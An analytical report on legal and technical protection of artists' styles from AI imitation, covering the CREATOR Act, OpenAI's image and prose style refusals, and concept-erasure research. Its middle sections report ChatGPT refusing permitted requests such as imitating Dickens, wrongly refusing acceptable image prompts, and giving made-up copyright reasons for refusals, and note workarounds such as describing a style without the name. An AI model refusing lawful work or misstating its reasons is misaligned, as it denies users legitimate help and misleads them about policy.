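The Graphic Artists Guild supports the bill, as does Fabiola Lara, a Philadelphia illustrator who appears in a press release from Rep. Beth Van Duyne's office. According to Adobe, an AI platform approached Lara with imitations of her work to show what its technology could do. The bill might not help her much, because she was not misled and the platform may have needed no special configuration to make the pictures. A court would also have to decide whether showing them to her in a sales pitch was commercial exploitation.

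### How strong is the case for a right in style?

Supporters argue that an artist should have a right to stop AI from imitating her. They say that AI imitates artists faster and on a larger scale than any person could, that the imitations replace the artist's work, and that the models use her own pictures to make them.

The point about scale is true, but the bill addresses scale poorly. A user who sells one imitation of Vera could owe $10,000, while a company whose generator produces a million imitations for its users would owe nothing if it had not singled her out. A rule aimed at large sellers or at the product itself would address scale more directly.

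Generated images could also plausibly replace artists' work, especially commissions, although there is little direct evidence of how much income artists have lost to imitation of their styles. A hotel that wants a harbour scene with Vera's atmosphere may accept a generated one. But much of the work artists fear losing does not depend on their individual styles. Ortiz described a typical job: a client explains what they want, and the artist sends sketches, revises them and paints a final version. She said AI could replace the artist at every stage. A right in style would not stop a studio from replacing her with AI that generates ordinary fantasy castles, because the studio would not be imitating her style.

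The strongest moral argument is that the developer used the artist's own work. A human rival has to spend years learning Vera's style, whereas the developer copied her pictures and now sells the result to her clients. But this argument supports control over training, which the bill barely regulates. The bill does not require Vera to show that the model learned from her pictures, and it bars lawsuits under the new right over training alone.

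One clause could even hurt Ortiz in a copyright case. It provides that a system's ability to produce pictures resembling an artist's work creates no inference that the developer trained it on that work. Ortiz relies on nearly the same inference when she argues that a generator recognises her name because it learned from her pictures. Another clause preserves existing copyright protection, so a court might apply the rule only to cases under the new act, but developers would certainly cite it in copyright cases.

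### The objections

Critics most often complain that nobody can say where a style begins and ends. Like Ortiz, James Grimmelmann, a technology law professor at Cornell, pointed out that "style" can mean either a genre or one person's manner (Mak, 2026, *Congress wants artists to own their aesthetic*). Mark Lee, an intellectual property lawyer, thought this ambiguity would make the law unenforceable (Landymore, *New Law Would Give Artists Sweeping Protections Against AI Stealing Their Work*).

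The bill would protect only "identifiable visual elements, taken together", that appear consistently in an artist's published work and that the public associates with her. This is better than nothing, but it would reward artists for repeating themselves. Vera's early watercolours lack her broken line, so a defendant could argue that the line is not consistent. Requiring public association also favours famous artists. *Will the CREATOR Act protect artists from AI theft?* (Conway, 2026) concludes that lesser-known artists will probably have more trouble proving their style. In it, Irina Tarsis, founder of the Center for Art Law, notes that the bill does not explain how to identify a style.

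Van Duyne said the test was whether an ordinary person could easily tell that somebody was imitating the artist. Such a person can see that two pictures look alike, but the likeness doesn't show whether the rust and green came from Vera or from the 1970s posters that used the same colours.

Requiring intent solves part of this problem. A prompt such as "in the style of Vera" shows whom the user meant to imitate, so he can hardly say he was thinking of old posters, and accidental liability is unlikely. A court would still have to decide how close he came by comparing his picture with a whole body of work.

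Landymore also worries that a company such as Disney could use the law to claim more than it does now. The bill makes that harder by defining an artist as a human individual, so Disney could not claim to be the artist behind its house style. But artists could sell the right, and a publisher could demand it as a condition of Vera's next commission. On a literal reading, Vera would then need the publisher's permission to sell pictures she made with AI in her own style.

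When Congress first discussed a federal publicity right, Rothman (2023) warned in *Federal Right of Publicity Takes Center Stage in Senate Hearing on AI* that a law letting people transfer such rights leaves them more open to exploitation. A coalition that includes the digital-rights group EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union made a similar objection to the NO FAKES Act, pointing out that a background actor could sign away the rights to his own face in a release form. Congress could avoid the problem by letting artists license the right for limited periods but never sell it.

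The bill covers only pictures made materially with AI, which is meant to protect human artists, but its complaints procedure weakens that protection. If an illustrator called Tom drew by hand in a line much like Vera's, someone who holds Vera's rights could get his pictures removed by stating a good-faith belief that he had used those rights without authorisation. The notice would not have to include evidence that Tom had used AI. Tom could object under penalty of perjury, but the website would then wait at least ten business days before restoring the pictures, and he could lose sales in the meantime, for example before Christmas. He could claim at least $5,000 if the complainant had knowingly misrepresented the facts, which might discourage careless notices.

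The bill could also restrict free speech. It has exceptions for commentary, criticism, news and some parody, but no general fair use defence. Grimmelmann warned that it could therefore punish someone who starts from an artist's style and makes something original. The exception for satire covers work that comments on the artist or her style, so a cartoon that used Vera's style to mock a port authority would have to rely on the broader exception for commentary. Its maker could not be sure of winning.

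Adobe says that the bill does not restrict fan work, but the text contains no exception for it. The bill defines public distribution as making a work available "whether for sale or otherwise". Fans who post pictures for free would therefore depend on a court limiting liability to commercial uses, which it might do because the bill lists public distribution among forms of commercial exploitation.

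### A human imitator, a dead artist and anime

Much of the argument depends on the technology. If Tom deliberately copies Vera's style by hand and sells the results honestly, he takes her customers just as a generator might, but the bill doesn't cover him. The best reason for exempting him is that he can produce only a few pictures a week. But a workshop of fifty painters could flood a small market, and the bill would allow it. Yet Tom could become liable if he generated a rough version in Vera's style and painted over it, even if the finished picture looked exactly like one he had made entirely by hand. The objections to a rule for everyone are weaker against a rule limited to AI, but courts applying the narrower rule would have to investigate how each picture was made.

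The argument from livelihood mostly disappears when an artist dies. She can't lose another commission, though her family may depend on licensing her work. The bill would protect a style for ten years after death, and heirs could renew the right five years at a time, up to fifty years after death, so Van Gogh's style would stay free. Protection for Jack Kirby, the comic-book artist who helped create many of Marvel's heroes and died in 1994, could last until 2044, but the bill does not clearly say whether his heirs could claim the later years after missing the earlier renewals. Creative Commons uses Kirby to ask whether later artists who evoke his work are copying him. So many comic artists have learned from Kirby that a claim on his behalf would come close to a claim over part of a genre.

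The bill excludes genres, movements and commonly used styles, so it would not cover a request for "an anime hero", which does not refer to a particular artist. The pictures that made the issue famous are a harder case. Users asked ChatGPT for portraits in the style of Studio Ghibli, which is a company and so does not qualify as an artist. Hayao Miyazaki, its best-known director, might bring his own claim, but he would have to show that the public associates the look with him rather than with the studio, whose many animators helped to create it. Even if a Ghibli picture is easy to recognise, as the journalist Rob Alderson said in Conway's article, that does not establish which person owns the look.

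The case for a new right is strongest where an AI picture misleads buyers about who made it. A right that covered only these cases and that artists could not sell would avoid most of these objections. It would overlap heavily with false endorsement claims, but fixed damages and a removal procedure would still help someone like Burnham, who cannot easily find or sue the people imitating him. Rothman makes a similar point about publicity rights. She thinks fixed damages are usually the best way, and sometimes the only one, for ordinary people to recover money and get legal help. The market-effect part of the bill is much harder to defend, because it would let an artist win against an honest competitor over features nobody has managed to define.

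The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Even if the next Congress adopted it unchanged, the bill would not require developers of general-purpose image generators to stop accepting prompts that contain Vera's name.

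## Which requests do AI companies refuse, and on whose authority?

No American law requires the developer of an image generator to refuse a prompt that contains Vera's name, but some companies do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the DALL·E image generators, adopted such a rule in 2023, although one of its lawyers had already said that the law did not require it.

Che Chang, OpenAI's deputy general counsel, told a San Francisco conference that the company would soon stop users from making pictures in the style of living artists, "even though it's not legally necessary" (Eslinger, 2023, *OpenAI To Bar Users From Copying Living Artists, Atty Says*). The moderator had asked him about artists who complained that DALL·E let other people make unlawful versions of their work. Chang replied that some artists objected to AI companies training on their art, while others objected to products that made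 similar art. The new rule addressed only the second objection. OpenAI hoped to keep training on artists' work, because teaching a machine a task takes many examples.

OpenAI stopped letting users imitate a style, which was almost certainly legal, but kept training on artists' pictures without permission, the legality of which was in serious dispute. This choice makes more sense commercially than legally, since an image generator needs pictures but doesn't need Vera's name.

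### The rule for living artists

OpenAI announced its next image model, DALL·E 3, that autumn, with the promised refusal. In *About DALL·E 3*, the company also offered creators a way to keep their pictures out of the training data for future models.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document on the model's risks and safeguards, explains that the rule was a response to the model's ability to produce pictures resembling some artists' work when prompts contained their names. This had "raised important questions and concerns within the creative community". OpenAI added a refusal and promised to maintain a blocklist of living artists' names. The card deals with copyright under a separate heading, which covers characters, designs and brands. OpenAI thus presented the style rule as a response to artists' concerns and did not suggest that imitating their work broke the law.

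When a user asked ChatGPT for a picture, ChatGPT either declined or wrote a more detailed prompt and passed it to DALL·E 3. Other software compared the text with blocklists, and classifiers (programs trained to sort material into categories) checked users' messages and the finished pictures. For artists' styles, however, the DALL·E 3 system card mentions only the refusal and the list of names. It describes no check that compares a finished picture with an artist's work.

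The rule therefore depended on recognising an artist's name. Refusing a request does not change the image model's weights, so the model kept whatever it had learned about Vera. If her name was not on the list and ChatGPT did not recognise her as a living artist, the request would probably go through. The card does not explain how artists are added to the list.

### What the DALL·E 3 instruction withheld

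On 7 October 2023, four days after the date on the card, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted part of the instructions that ChatGPT followed when it wrote prompts for DALL·E 3. ChatGPT was to avoid the style of any artist whose last work was made within the past 100 years, such as Picasso and Frida Kahlo, but it could name artists who had stopped working earlier, such as Van Gogh and Klimt. This rule differed from the one OpenAI had announced. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* described much the same 100-year rule.

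Kahlo died in 1954 and Picasso in 1973, so the instruction covered many artists outside the public rule, which applied to living artists. The system card also hints at this broader restriction, since it illustrates the problem with two cat pictures, one from a prompt for a "Picasso-inspired" cat and the other from the same prompt without his name.

If a user asked for an artist on the wrong side of the line, ChatGPT was to answer "I can't reference this artist" and leave the policy itself unmentioned. It then had to write a prompt for the picture anyway, in three steps:

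1. Replace the artist's name with three adjectives that capture the main features of the style.
2. Add an artistic movement or period for context.
3. Name the artist's main medium.

Suppose a user asked for a desert market in the style of Vera, and ChatGPT recognised her. It might have sent DALL·E 3 a prompt for a desert market in a "rough, brooding, spacious" style, as contemporary illustration in ink and colour wash. This prompt keeps the market, the medium and a description of her manner but omits her name, so the image model cannot draw directly on whatever it had learned from captions that mentioned her.

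How much of Vera's style survives depends on the adjectives. "Rough, brooding, spacious" would suit hundreds of illustrators, and the result might not remind anyone of her, while "broken-lined, rust-coloured, vast-skied" would bring back most of what makes her recognisable. Both sets follow the instruction, but the second follows it better because it captures more of what is distinctive about her. The rule therefore withheld less of her style when ChatGPT carried out the substitution more skilfully.

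The substitution probably also protected an isolated artist better than one who had founded a movement. ChatGPT could replace Picasso's name with "Cubism", which conveys much of the look of many of his pictures. Vera belongs to no named school, so "contemporary illustration" conveys very little about her work. This difference may be reasonable, since defenders of the copyright rule want to keep shared styles, such as those of movements, free to use.

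There is little direct evidence of how closely the substitute pictures matched the named artists' styles. The system card shows its two cat pictures side by side but doesn't measure their resemblance to Picasso's style, and both prompts already mention abstract features and bright, bold colours. Su and colleagues found that an artist's name had less effect in long prompts, like those ChatGPT wrote, but that result came from SDXL, a different model.

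An ordinary refusal would have left the user to work out how to describe Vera's pictures. Under this instruction, ChatGPT refused to use her name but wrote the description itself, so even someone who admired her prints but could not have said why got a usable description of her style.

Removing artists' names from prompts may still have been useful to OpenAI, because it gives artists less to complain about even if the pictures are much the same. In *Andersen*, the artists complained that companies had built products that respond to artists' names.

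### Individual artists and studios

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI released a new image generator in GPT-4o. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) repeats the earlier passage about artists' concerns almost word for word. It calls OpenAI's approach "conservative" while the company learns how the creative community uses the tool, and again describes refusing requests for images in the style of a living artist. It doesn't mention a 100-year cutoff or a blocklist.

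The new generator could also transform uploaded pictures. A user could upload one of Vera's prints and ask for a desert market in the same style, without typing her name. The passage on artists' styles does not discuss uploads, so it is unclear whether the refusal was meant to cover them.

Within days, users were turning their photographs into pictures that looked like Studio Ghibli films. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shown off the ability. Some users then received a message that ChatGPT could not use the style because of copyright. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, OpenAI said it still blocked the style of "individual living artists" but permitted "broader studio styles", which people had used for original fan creations.

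This explanation does not fit the copyright messages. When The Decoder tested requests itself, some produced the warning and others produced a Ghibli-style picture. It suspected that the language model had made up the restriction, which seems reasonable because the warnings contradicted what OpenAI said it allowed. A chatbot's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence of its developer's policy.

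In OpenAI's tests, the chatbot's refusals blocked acceptable requests as well as forbidden ones. One test used prompts from outside testers who were trying to get around the safeguards. Adding the chatbot's refusals to the other filters reduced the share of cases with forbidden output from 4.5% to 2.9%, but it raised the share of acceptable requests wrongly refused from about 6% to 14%. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, wrong refusals stayed below 1%. These figures combine all of OpenAI's image policies, and the card gives no separate result for artists' styles.

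The distinction between a person and a studio was hard to apply to Ghibli. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had policies against images that "directly mimic any living artists' work". PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* noted that Hayao Miyazaki is alive. OpenAI's rule should therefore block a request for "Miyazaki" and allow one for "Studio Ghibli", although the user probably wants the same picture. Lightcap's wording also differs from the card's. Directly mimicking someone's work sounds like copying a particular picture, which is much closer to what copyright forbids than drawing a new subject in the artist's style.

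If Vera hired two assistants and traded as Night Harbour Studio, a user could presumably ask for the studio's style, even though the pictures would not have changed. The distinction is easier to defend for Ghibli than for a studio of three, because Ghibli's look is the work of many people and an imitation is less of an affront to any one of them. The exception was also convenient for OpenAI, because it let a hugely popular use of a new product continue.

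OpenAI was relaxing other image rules at the same time. It stopped blocking pictures of adult public figures by default and let those who objected opt out. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at the company, wrote that AI lab employees should not be the "arbiters" of what people may create. She did not discuss copyright.

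OpenAI allowed images of a public figure's face unless that person objected, but refused to imitate a living artist's style even without an objection. The law would suggest the opposite, because a famous person has a fairly strong claim over commercial use of her face and almost none over her style of drawing. OpenAI had a reason to treat public figures more freely, since pictures of them can serve education, satire and political debate. But these are judgements about what is useful and what upsets people, and OpenAI could make them without consulting the law of style.

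### The image rules in 2026

Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) discusses artists' styles. The September card reports tests on sexual images, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse and other wrongdoing. It also has a miscellaneous category that includes religious figures and compromising pictures of real people, but it does not mention artists there.

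OpenAI may have kept the refusal despite the omission. Both cards describe safeguards built on those of the previous version, and both refer to checks against the company's policies without listing every policy. They focus on new dangers from more realistic images, such as convincing deepfakes, and imitating an illustrator is not one of them. Still, artists could learn from the 2023 card that OpenAI had a rule about them, whereas they cannot tell from the 2026 cards whether they are still covered and would have to type their own names into ChatGPT to find out.

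### ChatGPT and named authors

In July 2026 journalists noticed that ChatGPT was also declining to imitate novelists. Ars Technica, a technology news site, asked it for stories in the style of Stephen King, Charles Dickens, Ernest Hemingway, J.K. Rowling and Amy Tan. According to the Polish report *Chciałam tekst jak od Sapkowskiego czy Miłosza. ChatGPT* (Spider's Web, 2026), the chatbot would not imitate any of the novelists directly and each time offered an original text with some of the same general qualities. For King, it said it could not write in his "exact style or closely imitate his distinctive voice" and proposed a piece built on small-town dread.

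Reports differ on whether the refusal covers dead authors, mostly because they draw on tests from different weeks. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) describes a comparison of five chatbots, published by the research outlet No Latency on 15 July, in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but agreed to imitate dead ones, even those who had died recently. It reports that by 27 July Ars Technica was getting refusals for Dickens and Hemingway as well. On 28 July, Keverenge's *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (2026) cited the No Latency results as ChatGPT's current behaviour, and so said that it would still imitate Dickens and Hemingway.

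The later tests show that ChatGPT did refuse to imitate at least some dead authors:

| Author | Died | ChatGPT's response, late July 2026 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Marlowe | 1593 | Imitated | Keverenge |
| William Shakespeare | 1616 | Imitated | Keverenge |
| Charles Dickens | 1870 | Declined | Ars Technica |
| Ernest Hemingway | 1961 | Declined | Ars Technica |
| John Steinbeck | 1968 | Declined | Fast Company |
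| Agatha Christie | 1976 | Declined | Engadget |
| Czesław Miłosz | 2004 | Declined | Spider's Web |

The Next Web inferred that OpenAI had extended its restriction from living authors to all authors still in copyright. The inference rests on ChatGPT's statement to Engadget that Christie's "works are still under copyright". It fits most of the table but doesn't explain the Dickens refusal, which The Next Web also reports, because his novels have been out of copyright for generations. Perhaps OpenAI told the model to avoid named authors in general, and the model made an exception for Shakespeare because his work is so old. Seven names are too few to decide between such explanations, and a chatbot can answer the same request differently on another day.

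The refusals were uneven among living authors too. SAYS's *You Can No Longer Ask ChatGPT To Write Like Famous Writers*, from Malaysia, reports that ChatGPT declined to imitate the novelist Ahadiat Akashah but imitated Ramlee Awang Murshid, A. Samad Said and Hilal Asyraf. This could be because ChatGPT relies on a fixed list of names that includes only some Malaysian writers, or because the model classifies authors as well known or not case by case. Either way, an author's protection would depend partly on how famous OpenAI or its model judges her to be.

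SAYS reports that an OpenAI representative declined to give a reason for the change, and The Next Web reports that the company did not answer Ars Technica's questions. The December version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, had no rule on imitating authors' prose, according to The Next Web.

Journalists mostly attributed the refusals to fear of lawsuits. Spider's Web and Hajdari's *Copyright win* both mentioned the $1.5 billion that Anthropic must pay to authors. That case is a poor guide to the motive, because the money was for books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, and refusing to write like Stephen King would not have reduced it. The suits against OpenAI are a better explanation. One complaint quoted by The Next Web refers to ChatGPT's "uncanny ability to generate text similar to" copyrighted work. If judges come to accept market dilution,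 a record of refusing to imitate authors could also help OpenAI's fair use defence. This is still a guess about motive, and Google's behaviour is slight evidence against it. Google also faces a copyright suit from publishers, yet its Gemini chatbot readily imitated living authors in the No Latency tests.

### What a reader still gets from ChatGPT

Like the DALL·E 3 instruction, the refusals still give the user a substitute. When Fast Company asked for writing in Steinbeck's style, ChatGPT declined, then supplied a 750-word story set in the Depression without being asked. According to Hajdari, ChatGPT said the story drew on broader qualities such as "stark naturalism, economic hardship, vivid rural landscapes". Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* describes a similar experience with Christie and concludes that the refusal was more of a disclaimer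 than "a hard no".

Keverenge asked ChatGPT to rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* in King's style. ChatGPT again declined to copy him directly, then produced a version that it said "captures the hallmarks of his style", including conversational narration, creeping dread and vivid small details. This describes an imitation of King's style, so ChatGPT had refused only a closer resemblance, which it called his "exact style" and did not define.

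The difference may still matter to readers. Spider's Web found the substitutes for Miłosz and the fantasy writer Andrzej Sapkowski far from the originals. Hajdari reports that early testers often found the results flat, with short paragraphs and little of the original's force. These are impressions from a few samples, and nobody in these reports compared those samples with what ChatGPT wrote before the change. It may already have imitated Sapkowski poorly.

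Hajdari also notes the obvious workaround of describing the author's style without giving the name. Under the DALL·E 3 instruction, ChatGPT had to come up with the description itself. Here it often offers one unprompted, and a user who wants something closer to King can add to it. The Next Web quotes a Reddit user who complained that their carefully developed prompts no longer worked.

### Other companies' choices

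The No Latency comparison found no common rule among the chatbots. ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, refused to imitate living authors. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied but added remarks about originality, and Gemini simply complied. Accounts of the study differ slightly, with Keverenge adding that Perplexity also refused to imitate dead authors. The study covered only 35 responses, about seven per chatbot, so it is good evidence that the companies differed in July but not of exactly which requests each would refuse.

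Companies that make image generators have differed just as widely. Midjourney's chief executive circulated the list of artists' names that became evidence in *Andersen*. In 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had loosened its image rules and that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, had almost no restrictions on image generation.

One of the strictest written rules is Adobe's, which applies to contributors to Adobe Stock, its marketplace for pictures and video. The *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars contributors of AI-generated work from using an artist's name in a title, keyword or prompt. It also bars phrases such as "in the style of", "inspired by" and "in the tradition of". The policy does not distinguish between living and dead artists, and it also covers real people, fictional characters and the names of films, comics and buildings.

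Adobe's rule, unlike OpenAI's, covers the sale of a picture as well as its making. The ban on names in titles and keywords comes closest to existing law, since a picture of a mountain railway listed under "Vera" would appear when buyers searched for her work. The ban on names in prompts goes well beyond existing law and must also be hard to enforce, because contributors who use another company's generator can withhold their prompts.

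Adobe's policy is also stricter on AI-generated work than on human work. Human illustrators may submit "illustrative editorial" content that refers to an artist, if the reference is relevant, but contributors of AI-generated work may not. Adobe gives no reason for this on the policy page. The CREATOR Act, which Adobe supports, makes the same distinction.

An artist's name can also stop working in an image generator when no company has decided to block it. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022, replaced OpenAI's text encoder with one trained on different data, and users found that names such as Greg Rutkowski's had much less effect. Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, denied the widespread assumption that the company had deleted the artists' pictures from the training data. The engineering change gave Rutkowski some of what he wanted, and users received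 no refusal or explanation. An artist who finds that her name has no effect in a generator therefore cannot conclude that its developer has a policy about her.

### How the companies' lines compare with copyright

None of these rules follows the line that copyright draws. Each can be set against a case that copyright would treat differently:

| Rule | Whom it covers | A case that copyright treats differently |
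|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published image rule | Living artists | If Vera died tomorrow, the rule would stop covering her, but copyright in *The Ferry* would last another 70 years |
| DALL·E 3 instruction | Artists who made their last work within 100 years | Edvard Munch painted into the 1940s, so the rule covered him, but his copyrights expired in most of Europe at the end of 2014 |
| OpenAI's exception for studios | Individuals only | A studio's films have copyright just as a painter's pictures do |
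| ChatGPT's refusals for prose | Many named authors, including Dickens | Dickens's novels have no copyright left |
| Adobe Stock | Every artist | Anyone may reprint a Van Gogh, but a contributor may not put his name in a prompt |

OpenAI's 100-year cutoff comes closest to copyright law. In the United States, copyright in older published works generally lasts 95 years from publication, so an artist who stopped working a century ago will usually have no pictures still protected there. OpenAI may have chosen 100 years because a round number is easy for a chatbot to apply and leaves a margin of safety.

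Even a cutoff that matched the copyright term exactly would differ from copyright law, which never covers a style and so sets no date on which one becomes free. The Next Web suggested that ChatGPT stays within the law by withholding an author's exact style and supplying only the mood. But an exact imitation of King's voice, in new sentences about new characters, would take nothing from his books that copyright clearly protects. A looser imitation that reused his plot might infringe.

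Close imitation carries some extra risk. A model told to sound exactly like King may reproduce one of his sentences, and Sobel would argue that enough shared features can amount to protected expression. A cautious company could reasonably refuse such requests for those reasons, as a precaution that the law does not require, but OpenAI has not said that this is why it refuses them.

ChatGPT's answer about Agatha Christie blurred that difference. Her 1926 novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* entered the American public domain in January 2022, so an American publisher may print all of it without permission. Her later books are still in copyright there, but copyright does not prevent anyone from writing a new mystery in her style.

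## How is a style removed from a model, and does it stay removed?

When a chatbot declines to draw like Vera, the image model behind it can still do so. To change the model itself, a developer can delete her pictures from the training data and train a new model, or edit the existing model's weights so that her name no longer produces her look. Only retraining gives the developer a model that hasn't learned from her 200 pictures. Editing the weights, or filtering prompts or finished pictures, doesn't change what the model was trained on.

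Retraining a model takes far too much computing to repeat for each artist. Stability AI used 150,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to train Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data from which it had filtered sexual images, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). Retraining also removed less nudity than the researchers did by editing the weights of an older version of the model. On 4,703 test prompts, the older version produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, the retrained model produced 417, and the edited model produced 134.

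A company that runs its own generator can rely on filters, which cost little. Filters offer less protection once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the filter out. Research on removing styles has therefore concentrated on concept erasure, which means editing the weights so that an artist's name no longer produces that artist's style. Concept erasure is a kind of machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen data or ideas without retraining the model from scratch.

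### Steering a name away from its look

Gandikota and Materzyńska's team called their method Erased Stable Diffusion. It needs only the artist's name and no pictures. At each step of making a picture, an image model predicts which part of it is still noise. The method trains the model so that, when the prompt is "Van Gogh", it makes this prediction instead of its usual one:

ε(x,t) − η[ε(x,c,t) − ε(x,t)]

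- x is the partly noisy picture, and t is the step that the process has reached.
- c is the prompt, "Van Gogh".
- ε(x,c,t) is the noise that the original model predicts with that prompt, and ε(x,t) is the noise it predicts with no prompt.
- η is a number that sets the strength of the erasure. The researchers used 1 for artists' styles.

The square brackets contain the difference that the words "Van Gogh" make to the prediction. An ordinary generator adds a multiple of that difference to the prediction without a prompt, which pushes the picture towards swirling brushwork. The formula subtracts it instead. If the original model predicts 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with "Van Gogh" for one of the numbers that make up the picture, the difference is 0.2. The edited model therefore learns to predict 0.3 when given the name, which pushes the picture away from his style about as strongly as the name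 used to push it towards that style.

The formula comes from a statement about probability. The researchers wanted a picture to become less likely the more strongly the original model would connect it with Van Gogh:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c|x)^η

Here P_old(c|x) is the probability that the label "Van Gogh" fits picture x. Bayes' rule rewrites it as a comparison of how likely the picture is with and without the prompt. The noise predictions indicate how to change a picture to make it more likely, so substituting them for the probabilities gives the subtraction above.

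The training uses two copies of the model. The copy being edited makes partly finished pictures from the prompt "Van Gogh". The other copy, whose weights stay fixed, predicts the noise in each picture twice, once with the prompt and once without. The formula combines the two predictions into a target, and the training adjusts the copy being edited towards it. The edit is complete after 1,000 rounds.

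The result depends heavily on which weights the training may change. Cross-attention layers connect the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. When the researchers changed the other layers, pictures in many other artists' styles also lost some of Van Gogh's look. When they changed only cross-attention, the effect appeared mainly when the prompt contained his name, so they recommended this version for removing artists' styles. This is a sensible way to protect other styles, but it mostly breaks the link between the artist's name and the style, which remains in the model. After such an edit for Vera, the prompt "a desert market by Vera" should no longer reproduce the style, but a prompt asking for broken ink lines and rust-coloured skies might.

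To find out whether people noticed the change, the researchers showed 13 participants five real works by an artist and then one more picture. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the last picture. The test covered a Japanese comic series and four artists, including Kelly McKernan, a plaintiff in *Andersen*.

| The extra picture | Average rating |
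|---|---|
| A real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| An imitation from the unedited model | 3.21 |
| A real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| An imitation after the generator was told to avoid the artist's name | 2.22 |
| An imitation steered away from the style, with the weights unchanged | 2.00 |
| An imitation after concept erasure | 1.12 |

The drop from 3.21 to 1.12 is large, even for a study with 13 participants. A picture by a similar human artist scored 3.16, so the edited model's pictures resembled the artist's work much less than an ordinary rival's would. That fits the formula, which pushes past a neutral result. The prompts all named the artist, with phrases such as "art by", so the study doesn't show whether a description without the name would still have produced the style.

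### Replacing the name with "painting" or "art"

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues aimed for a neutral result. They collected 200 prompts for ordinary paintings and had the model generate 1,000 pictures from them. They then added "in the style of Van Gogh" to the prompts and trained the model until its noise predictions for the longer prompts matched those for the plain ones. After this training, a request for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh gives an ordinary painting of olive trees. In the numerical example, the target would be near 0.5 rather than 0.3.

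The method takes about five minutes per artist, and it worked for Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and Greg Rutkowski. Kumari and colleagues reported that after they removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his famous picture until they removed that phrase as well. Removing his style also sometimes made pictures in Monet's style slightly worse.

A third method involves no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculated the new cross-attention weights directly. In these layers, a grid of weights, W, turns the numbers that represent a word into what the word contributes to the picture. The researchers looked for a new grid that would meet two demands:

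- For each name to be erased, such as "Kelly McKernan", the new grid should give what the old grid gave for a plain word such as "art".
- For each name to be kept, the new grid should give what the old one gave for that name.

If c is a name to erase, c* its replacement and k a name to keep, the method chooses the W that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ‖Wc − W_old c*‖² + Σ‖Wk − W_old k‖²

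Each term measures how far the new grid is from meeting one of the demands. An exact formula, which engineers call a closed-form solution, gives the best W, much as a formula gives the best straight line through a set of points. The edit therefore takes less than a minute.

The speed makes it possible to erase many artists' styles at once, up to a point. The researchers took 1,000 artists, erased the styles of some and tried to keep the rest, then tested the model on 30,000 captions from a standard collection of everyday photographs. In the table, a lower distance means better pictures, and a higher match means pictures that fit their captions better.

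| Artists erased | Distance from real pictures | Match with the caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 |

Erasing 500 artists' styles made the model bad at drawing ordinary scenes that have nothing to do with art. Midjourney's list of artists' names was about nine times as long. The limit may apply only to this method, because *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports erasing 1,000 styles by editing the text encoder instead. It also confirms that the earlier method ruins the model by the time it has erased 500 styles.

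### How researchers measure a style

Testing an erasure requires deciding whether a picture still has the style. One common method uses a classifier trained to identify the artist. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) ran 50 prompts through each edited model and checked whether "Van Gogh" was among the classifier's top three predictions. Other researchers use CLIP to score how well a picture matches the artist's name.

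Another approach is to measure how much the pictures change. *DuMo* (2025) uses scores that estimate how different two pictures look to a person, so a good method should score high on the erased style and low on the others. When the target was Van Gogh, Erased Stable Diffusion scored 0.40 on his style and 0.26 on the others, while the closed-form method scored 0.25 and 0.05. The closed-form method had the larger gap between the two scores, but Erased Stable Diffusion had the larger gap when the target was Rembrandt. A large change doesn't prove success, because some of the pictures meant to lose Van Gogh's style also lost the composition of the originals, which *DuMo* treats as excessive erasure.

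All these tests assume that the artist has a recognisable style and that the model copies it. Moayeri, Basu and colleagues checked both assumptions in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), using a tool called ArtSavant. They collected about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists, with at least 100 by each, and trained a classifier on 80% of them. The classifier attributed 72.8% of the remaining paintings to the right artist. It attributed at least half of an artist's remaining paintings to them for 89.3% of the artists. The other artists had styles very similar to someone else's.

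The researchers then asked three models for pictures, using the titles of real paintings and the artists' names. On average, the classifier matched the results to the intended artist for only 20.2% of the artists. For 16 artists, it recognised at least three quarters of the pictures. These included Van Gogh and Monet, but also Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka, who were both alive at the time. The low 20.2% average suggests that these older models imitated most of the artists poorly. It could also mean that a classifier trained on real paintings misses imitations that a person would notice.

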